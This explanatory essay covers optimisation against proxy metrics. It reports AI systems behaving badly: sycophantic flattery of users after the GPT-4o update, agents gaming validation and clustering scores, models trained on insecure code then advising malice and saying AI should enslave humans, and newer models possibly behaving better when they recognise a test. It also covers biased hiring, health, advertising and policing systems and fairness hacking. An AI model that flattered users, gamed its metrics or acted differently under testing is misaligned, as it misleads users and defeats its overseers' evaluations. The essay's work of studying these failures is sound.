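After training, the chance of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is its chance under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. The strength of the training, $\beta$, is the weight given to the score compared with staying close to the starting model.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. When people compare an agreeing answer with an otherwise similar correction, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.2 higher. The formula then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$.

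| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-ranked answer, however small its lead. If the answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny scoring advantage for agreeing with the user decides the winner. The best of 16 then agrees unless all 16 are corrections, which means it agrees 97% of the time. Real answers also differ in other ways. If those differences give the scores a standard deviation of 1, an advantage of 0.2 makes the best of 16 agree only about 26% of the time.

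A few very high scores can reverse optimisation's effect on sycophancy. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 0.1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections score higher on average, and the highest-scoring of 10 answers agrees with the user only 5% of the time. But 1,000 answers will almost certainly include one of the rare answers that score 3, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 agrees 99% of the time. A developer who tested only the best of 10 would conclude that optimisation reduces sycophancy.

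Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the language model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

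Choosing the best of more answers made agreement more common on those questions, as the theory predicts, but less common on the others. So optimising for approval does not always increase sycophancy, and on most of these questions it encouraged the model to correct the user. Across all the questions, however, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

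Shapira and colleagues expect less sycophancy when the people comparing answers did not write the question, though their study did not test this. They reason that people judging answers to their own question may favour one that repeats their own misconception. A thumbs-up button in a chat app has this weakness, because the person clicking it is usually the one who asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

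On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

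The checks before release gave mixed results.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had also used. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well. This is like checking a hiring model against held-out data that contains the same prejudiced decisions as its training data.

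Monitoring after release caught the problem faster. By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

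This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift the signal caused.

### Limiting drift and correcting the data

The usual precaution is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the 2022 OpenAI experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, so it had about the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that other settings might give a different result.

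Stopping early can still be useful. In the table of predicted and gold scores, choosing from 150 answers gives a gold score of 1.00, while choosing from 60,000 gives 0.66. But developers can't see the true score, so it is hard to know when to stop. As a rough guide, Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation, although one found that it did not eliminate the problem.

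A limit on drift holds back good changes as well as bad ones. In the agreement example, limiting the training strength to 5 would still let agreement rise from 20% to 41%. Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and return agreement to 20%. They prove that this method gives the model closest to the normally trained one, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model.

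They have not tested whether the method preserves the other benefits of training, though they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. A chat model trained against an unreliable detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Developers can also correct the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the losing answer to add it. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models not to treat the feature as an improvement. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their scores on a general test of reward models, but the effect varied by feature.

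| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattering agreement | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the correction widened that gap. This counts as a failure because the measure uses people's choices as the correct answers, but a developer who wants a less sycophantic chat model might prefer the corrected version. These results cover only the reward models, so they don't show how much a chat model trained with them would improve.

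### Would narrower models and simpler metrics help?

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) wrote *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* in response to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. He argues that AI companies' training methods produce cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy because reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises for imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and test scores.

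He also suspects that the damage spreads. Companies keep adjusting one large model for coding, law, mathematics and other tasks, and each round of training may distort how the model performs on the others. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work.

The evidence on human approval partly supports his diagnosis. Reward models sometimes score agreement above accuracy, and training can amplify this. But on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models scored the correction higher, so the same kind of training can also make a model more truthful.

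Evidence also suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. In an experiment quoted in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, researchers trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The task was just as narrow in both cases, so narrowness alone can't explain this behaviour. The finding raises a problem for Acemoglu's remedy, because building a specialised model often means training a general one on a narrow task.

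Simpler metrics are not necessarily harder to game. A thumbs-up is a very simple metric, yet OpenAI's trouble began when it gave this kind of signal more influence. In BaitBench, agents gamed an ordinary validation score in more than half of the judgements. A simple metric is easier to understand and check, but it leaves out more of what people care about.

A narrow domain doesn't guarantee a good metric either. Amazon's agent only had to sort books into clusters, and it still raised its score with a useless result. On legal work, which is Acemoglu's own example, *There is no free benchmark* (by Guha, Zhang and colleagues) reports that little information exists about how well widely marketed AI tools perform, and that such models can invent facts and precedents. This suggests that someone would first have to develop reliable tests for specialised legal tools, though it doesn't show that they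 are worse than general chat models.

Acemoglu also predicts that models will become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. Gray Swan's tests have recently shown the opposite trend, with Claude Opus 5.5 cheating much less often than Claude Opus 5. However, some newer models may behave better when they recognise a test.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) accepts that AI systems can be distorted but argues that they can be highly capable at the same time. His main objection to confining them to safe domains is that it would prevent useful experiments and leave the remaining ones in the hands of a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people's faults. The GPT-4o episode gives him some support, since OpenAI found the problem and reversed the update within days of release. But some of its testers had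 noticed beforehand that something was wrong, and the company released the update because users had approved of it.

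## Have such loops harmed people outside the laboratory?

Automated systems have put people at a disadvantage in hiring, health care and advertising, but the evidence that optimisation caused the harm is uneven. It is strongest for advertising, where researchers ran controlled experiments on a live platform. In health care, researchers traced the harm to the choice of metric. In hiring, they measured unequal outcomes but could not examine the search that produced the models. For predictive policing, which sends officers where a model expects crime, a proof and simulations show how a system's own output could make its predictions less accurate, but they do not measure harm to real people.

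### Hiring models that had passed a fairness check

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for all of these employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. A model scored how they played, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. It did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

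Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built its models. They audited the company's code in 2020. The company paid for the audit, and some of its employees are co-authors of the paper.

To build a model, pymetrics asked at least 50 successful employees in the role to play the games. The model learned to tell these employees apart from a general sample of players, so its metric was resemblance to current staff, a proxy for doing the job well. A data scientist then searched for the combination of game features that gave the most predictive and least biased model. The company deployed the most accurate model that passed its fairness check, and deployed nothing if none passed. The models did not use race or gender as inputs.

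The check applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to decide which hiring practices need a closer look. It compares the share of a group's applicants that an employer selects, $s_g$, with the share for the group that does best:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{best}}}$$

In the version that Bommasani and colleagues used, there is adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 White applicants and 7 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.7, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If the numbers were 100 of 200 and 70 of 200, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

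Failing the four-fifths test does not prove discrimination. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) stress that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and call it a crude test that can flag practices that don't deserve scrutiny and miss some that do.

### Why pooled results looked fair

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the applications to every position and found no impact ratio low enough to cause concern. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. But US guidelines apply the impact-ratio test to each job separately, and when they tested the positions that way, many failed.

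| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, all positions pooled (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had selected the group at the best group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

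Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling the results for both kinds of job cancels out the differences. Pooling can also hide a gap when no position favours Black applicants, as in this invented case.

| Position | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
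|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 1,150 of 2,000 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

Only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so the real data probably look more like this table than like the warehouse and finance example. The average here hides the results for whole jobs, just as an average accuracy can hide the results for a small group.

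The positions that failed had more applicants than most, perhaps partly because chance is easier to rule out with more people. The study may also have missed some adverse impact, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported it.

Some groups defined by both race and gender fared even worse. Almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2020 audit had left out such groups because US regulators do not treat them as protected groups.

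### Did the search cause the gaps?

The hiring study cannot answer this, because Bommasani and colleagues could see how pymetrics's finished models treated applicants but could not see the development process or which other models the company could have chosen. They therefore could not say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, which also matters in US discrimination law.

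One possible reason why models passed the check but later failed is that the people in the check were unlike the real applicants. The check used more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their race and gender, and Wilson and colleagues could not confirm that they were representative of applicants for a given job. The company said it tested models again after deployment and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not examine that process.

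The selection rule may also have left little margin above 0.8. If the more accurate candidate models tended to have lower impact ratios, picking the most accurate one that passed would favour a model just above the threshold. A small difference between the test group and the applicants could then push its ratio below 0.8. Raghavan and Kim warn more generally that using such tests as a target during development could lead to gaming.

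Chance could add to this, because pymetrics also used the test group to compare candidate models during the search. If the group included 2,000 people of each race, chance would typically shift an impact ratio near 0.8 by about 0.03. A shift of that size could explain some narrow failures but not a ratio of 0.6.

The models' rejections also tended to fall on the same people. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If four unrelated models had each turned down 42% of applicants, about 3% of people would have received none. The study's comparison, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same data. The study had no independent measure of ability, so it can't rule out that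 some of these applicants may have been poor candidates.

Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, and the study's data end that December, so the results may not describe the models in use today. A 2025 US executive order put the legal theory behind adverse impact under scrutiny, and in May 2026 Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how that would affect employment law. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but the city's worked example appears to merge data from different employers, which could hide the gaps this study found.

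### When cost stands in for illness

In health care, the problem was the metric itself. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost of care as a proxy for how ill they were. But the health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

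Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients but $700 on Black patients, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $3,900. A White patient qualifies with four conditions, at $4,000, but a Black patient needs six, because five cost only $3,500.

In this example, the model can predict every patient's cost perfectly and still treat equally ill people differently. Searching longer for a better cost predictor would only enforce the unequal threshold more exactly. As with prejudiced labels, more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

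Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, 288 of every 1,000 would go to different people.

The scores and the patients' health diverged in the way we would expect from unequal spending, which is good evidence that the choice of metric caused the harm, but not that searching over more models made it worse. The estimate describes the algorithm as it was in 2019, but the lesson probably applies more widely. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient, seemingly effective proxies may be an important source of bias in many other settings.

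### Advertisements that found their own audience

Facebook's advertising system selects which people in an advertiser's target audience see an ad. Each time there is space for an ad, the system runs an auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, how likely people are to respond to the ad, and the ad's predicted relevance to that user.

Such an auction can turn a small predicted difference between groups into a complete split in who sees an ad. In a simplified version, an ad's value is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. An employer bids $1 per click, and the system predicts that 2.1% of men and 1.9% of women will click. The ad is worth 2.1 cents for a male user and 1.9 cents for a female user. If a rival ad is always worth 2 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. A classifier that labels every cook whose gender is unclear as a woman exaggerates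 a difference in the same way.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested Facebook's real ad system by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads that millions of users could see. In the main employment test, they advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. Each job had five versions of the ad. Four showed people who differed in race and gender, and one showed nobody.

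The audiences differed greatly. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The audiences for housing ads also varied, from about 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the property.

Competition from other advertisers has some influence on who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues changed only the daily budget, the audience went from more than 55% men at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach. But the job ads had the same budget and faced the same competition, so competition can't explain the differences between them, and their content must have affected their delivery.

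A further experiment showed that the system did not need to learn this from users' reactions. The researchers used pictures of things stereotypically associated with men or women. They made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the "male" images and about 45% men for the "female" ones, whether or not people could see them. Facebook's software must have been classifying the images automatically. The steering occurred even though the ads had the more neutral goal of reaching as many people as possible, rather than getting clicks.

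Of the four cases, this is the clearest evidence that an automated system's own optimisation changed who got an opportunity. But the researchers studied only their own ads and did not measure whether anyone missed a job or a home. They had to infer race from location, using North Carolina voter records. A skewed audience is also not always unfair, since few people would object if an ad for country music reached mostly country music fans.

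In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. Ali and colleagues argued that this would not fix the problem they had found and might make it more important, because broader audiences leave the delivery system more choice over who sees an ad. In June 2022, the US Justice Department announced a settlement that did address delivery, in which Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to develop a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees housing ads.

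### Patrols that create their own data

A model's decisions can also change the data it learns from next. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and police on patrol discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this effect in a mathematical model and in PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police used until 2020. PredPol predicts future incidents in each area from past ones, and the police then patrol the areas with the highest predictions.

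Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and patrols find a crime on 10% of their visits to each. By chance or because of past policing, the records show 60 crimes in area A and 40 in area B. The police divide the next 1,000 patrols in the same proportion.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in the records | 60 | 40 |
| Next 1,000 patrols | 600 | 400 |
| New crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Updated records | 120 | 80 |
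| New crimes kept under the correction | 24 | 24 |

Without a correction, the new data seem to confirm the old, and area A keeps getting 60% of patrols even though it has no more crime than elsewhere. In the full model, chance also shifts the shares early on, and the long-run division depends on chance and the starting records instead of the crime rates.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard more of the crimes found in places where the police go more often. With two areas, the system keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. In the example, it keeps 40% of the discoveries from area A and 60% of those from area B, which gives 24 each. In general, if area A gets a share $p$ of patrols and the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the expected additions per patrol are:

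$$\text{A: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p), \qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for both areas, so the new records reflect only the crime rates. The police can apply the correction before the data enters the system, without changing the software.

The uncorrected model does worse when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues proved that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the model will eventually send every patrol to the second. They assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give the second area 52% of them.

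But "eventually" can mean a very long time. If each area starts with ten records and we ignore chance, the second area will get about 56% of patrols once there are 226 records, 61% at about 2,600 and 67% at about 30,000. A larger difference in crime rates speeds this up. So does deleting old records, because each new record then counts for more.

Crimes that residents report also limit the runaway effect, because they do not depend on where the police patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect true crime, the paper's formula gives the 10% area about 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. The proof that all patrols end up in one place therefore applies only to a system that learns from discoveries alone.

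The researchers then ran simulations with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, a fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first. When their mathematical model used only crimes discovered by police, it eventually sent every patrol to that area. PredPol's predictions varied widely between simulated years, and including residents' reports did not reliably solve the problem. With the correction, the predictions stayed close to the fair division but were still noisy.

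These simulations do not show what happened to residents of a real city. According to Ensign and colleagues, earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac modelled what would happen if Oakland used PredPol to look for drug crime. But the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites that work as showing that PredPol reinforces inequality by marking mostly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots.

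The correction also assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate everywhere. If officers record the same behaviour more often in one neighbourhood than in another, the corrected system will still predict more crime in the first.

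## Does adding fairness to the objective solve the problem?

Adding fairness to the objective can narrow the gap that a loop measures, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. But a fairness measure is also a proxy, and a loop can satisfy it with a useless model or a lucky result on a small sample. A good fairness score is also no evidence that the labels were right.

### Three ways to do it

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which turns performance and fairness into one number:

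$$g(\lambda) = \alpha\,\rho(\lambda) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(\lambda)$$

Here $\rho$ is the predictive performance of a setting $\lambda$, $\phi$ is its fairness, and $\alpha$ is the weight on performance. With a constraint, the operator instead sets a limit on the gap between groups, and the loop searches for the most accurate candidate within that limit. The third method returns the Pareto front for performance and fairness, and a person chooses a candidate from it.

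The table shows four invented models, with fairness calculated as 1 minus the gap.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted sum, α = 0.9 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 20 points | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| B | 83% | 8 points | 0.839 | 0.848 | 0.875 |
| C | 80% | 4 points | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.880 |
| D | 80% | 10 points | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.850 |

The weighted sum picks A, B or C, depending on $\alpha$. A limit of 10 points picks B and a limit of 5 points picks C. The Pareto front contains A, B and C, but not D, because B is more accurate and fairer than D.

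All three methods need someone to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) criticises constraints because a constraint targets a single trade-off, which may not be achievable, and doesn't show people the alternatives. A weighted sum can also miss options. If B had an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 13 points, it would still be on the front, but no value of $\alpha$ would select it over both A and C. Cruz and colleagues found that real fronts rarely have this shape.

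### Early evidence from tuning

Perrone, Donini and colleagues, in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, added a constraint to Bayesian optimisation, which normally tries the setting with the largest expected improvement (EI). Their version multiplies that by the estimated probability that the setting $x$ will keep the gap $c(x)$ within the limit $\epsilon$:

$$\text{cEI}(x) = \text{EI}(x)\,P\big(c(x) \le \epsilon\big)$$

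A setting with an expected improvement of 1 point and a 20% chance of meeting the limit scores 0.2. One with an expected improvement of 0.5 points and an 80% chance scores 0.4, so the tuner tries that one first.

This tuner reached its best result five times faster than random search on census income data, where selection rates for men and women could differ by at most 5 percentage points. In an example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation got stuck among accurate but unfair settings and found no model within that limit. Random search found one, but its accuracy was about 76%, no better than always predicting the more common outcome.

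Improving fairness may require only a small loss of accuracy. Among random forests that predicted reoffending, accepting 67% accuracy instead of 69% cut the fairness gap from 0.13 to 0.04. However, Perrone and colleagues used only training and validation sets, with no separate test set, so some of this gain may be luck.

Cruz and colleagues at Feedzai, a fraud detection software company, studied applications to open bank accounts, where a false alarm means that a bank refuses an honest applicant. The models that caught the most fraud had very different false alarm rates for different groups. The researchers then changed three common tuners to optimise a weighted sum of performance and fairness. These tuners found models that were 111% fairer on average than those from ordinary tuning, with only a 6% loss in performance.

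Both percentages are relative. Cruz and colleagues recommend measuring fairness in such cases as the ratio of the groups' false alarm rates, where 1 means the rates are equal. A 111% improvement could raise that ratio from 0.30 to 0.63, which is a large gain but still leaves one group with a much higher rate of false alarms.

The method also adds little computation, because the loop can calculate fairness from predictions it has already made. If nobody knows how much weight to give fairness, one version adjusts the weight during the search, raising it when the models found so far are accurate but unfair.

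### Searching the whole pipeline

Perrone's and Cruz's teams tuned only the models. In April 2026, Joana Simões and João Correia published *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, which tests a search that also chooses the training data and how to prepare it. They ran it 30 times on each of three datasets, splitting the data five different ways each time. Half of the searches optimised only performance, and the rest optimised a weighted sum of performance and fairness, with 80% of the weight on performance.

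The paper reports that fairness improved by 14.5% on average and predictive performance fell by 9.4%. However, averaging the percentage changes in its results table gives a smaller improvement of 10.5% and a larger loss of 11.5%. The results also varied greatly between datasets. In the table below, a negative change means a smaller gap. The third measure, ABROCA, compares groups at every possible cut-off.

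| Dataset | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | ABROCA | Positive cases the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | −4.2% | −1.4% | +7.6% | 64% → 61% |
| Credit cards | −30.3% | −25.6% | −3.8% | 37% → 26% |
| Bank marketing | −28.5% | −13.3% | +5.1% | 48% → 39% |

On the census data, the search lost some performance for almost no gain in fairness. One reason may be that Simões and Correia measured fairness as the difference between the best and worst results across every combination of age, race and sex. Some combinations contain so few people that one or two decisions can determine the result.

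In the searches that optimised for performance alone, fairness measures hardly changed as performance improved, so optimising this way did not make the gaps noticeably worse on these datasets.

### A useless model can be perfectly fair

A model that rejects everyone has no gap between groups. Simões and Correia realised that a search could exploit this, so they designed the performance part of their score to penalise it. Lower scores are better:

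$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\frac{\frac{1-\text{MCC}}{2} + (1-\text{TPR})}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\text{DP}+\text{EO}+\text{ABROCA}}{3}$$

MCC is the correlation between the model's decisions and the labels. TPR is the share of positive cases the model finds, which is zero if it rejects everyone. DP and EO are the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds.

The table applies this formula to the average held-out results for the credit card data and to a model that rejects everyone.

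| Model | Performance part | Fairness part | Score, α = 0.8 | Score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary search | 0.465 | 0.750 | 0.522 | 0.608 |
| From the fairness-aware search | 0.540 | 0.613 | 0.555 | 0.577 |
| Rejects everyone | 0.750 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the TPR term works as a safeguard and the useless model comes last. Without that term, the useless model would score 0.400, slightly above the ordinary model's 0.390. With equal weights, the useless model wins easily even when the TPR term is included. An operator who lowers $\alpha$ to give fairness more weight could therefore end up with the useless model.

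Milder versions of this are harder to spot. If a model selects 40% of one group and 20% of another, halving both rates also halves the gap without making anyone in the disadvantaged group better off. The fairness-aware models found fewer positive cases on all three datasets, so part of their improvement may have come from selecting fewer people.

The table also shows that, at $\alpha$ = 0.8, the models from the ordinary search score better on the fairness-aware objective than the models from the search that optimised it. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two datasets. Perhaps the gaps between tiny groups were so noisy that the fairness-aware search often picked models that only looked fair on its validation data. It also trained its models on about a third less data, which may have made them worse.

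### Fairness measures conflict

A loop can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Suppose a model selects the same share $t$ of suitable applicants and the same share $f$ of unsuitable ones in both groups. If the shares of suitable applicants in the groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the groups' selection rates differ by:

$$(t-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

In the invented hiring example at the start, the difference is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.3), or 24 points. Cutting it to 5 points while keeping the error rates equal would require $t-f$ to fall from 0.8 to about 0.17, which would make the model only slightly better than a lottery at recognising suitable applicants.

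*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes a famous dispute over the fairness of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave Black people medium or high risk scores more often than white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, and when reoffending rates differ between groups, a useful risk score cannot in general be fair in both senses.

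Small gaps may be good enough. Perrone and colleagues kept three gaps within 5 points at once on the census data and report that this reduced accuracy relatively little. But always predicting the more common outcome is right 76% of the time on that dataset, so even a small loss of accuracy can remove much of a model's value. Perrone and colleagues also say that a person, not an automatic system, must choose the definition of fairness.

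### Choosing a flattering measure

If fairness measures conflict, a company can test several and publish the one that makes its model look fair. Meding and Hagendorff call this fairness hacking. They trained a model on a US survey to predict patients' use of health care, then calculated 12 fairness measures by race. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people.

A company could also choose which groups to report. The survey had 134 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person was widowed, and some will show a gap by chance. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence when testing more attributes. For race, one measure showed a gap of 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After the correction for 134 tests, the interval included zero, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. The correction prevents false alarms, but a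 company could abuse it by testing many irrelevant attributes to make a real gap look like chance.

Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend choosing and justifying the groups and measures before looking at the results, and always reporting uncertainty. Registering the plan with a neutral party would make it harder to change later. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis, which reports results across many plausible design decisions instead of one. These remedies make selective reporting harder, but they can't show which measure is right.

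### Fair on one sample and unfair on the next

Even with an agreed measure, a model can look fair by luck. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names this problem after p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. The "D" stands for discrimination, and the problem can arise accidentally or deliberately.

Researchers trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to equalise selection rates for men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

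| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in logistic regression's best division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average, but in one division it looked like the fairest of the four. A developer who tested only on that division would choose the wrong model. A search over hundreds of models makes such chance results more likely.

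Averaging over many divisions solves this part of the problem but requires more training. It does not help if the model is used on different people. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the models in the county that contains Boston, logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points. In a more rural area nearby, the gap was 30.6 points. The random forest was the fairest model in the first area, but the support vector machine was the fairest in the second.

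They recommend that suppliers give customers an easy way to test a model's fairness on their own data, and that developers record every analysis they run. They point out that US courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a gap is not due to chance, and they argue that companies claiming a model is fair should face the same scrutiny.

### Harm that begins before the search

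Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, because harm can arise at any stage of a project and AutoML mostly covers only the modelling stage.

Adding a fairness constraint may not correct a badly chosen label. The developers of the health care algorithm made the mistake of using cost as a proxy for illness. Even if they had required equalised odds, with high cost as the label, a perfect cost predictor would have passed, because it would make no errors for either group.

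Weerts and colleagues still see good reasons to build such tools. People who know a field but not machine learning could state what they want and leave the technical method to the software. Faster searches would let them compare several trade-offs before deciding what fairness should mean in their case. A fair model for one problem rarely suits another, but the search procedure can be reused. They suggest calling these systems "fairness-aware" rather than "fair", so that users don't assume the result is fair.

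### The less discriminatory alternative

US discrimination law gives companies a reason to search for fairer models. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps of such a case. A rejected loan applicant first shows that the lender's model approves one group less often. The lender can reply that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative model that would serve the lender equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

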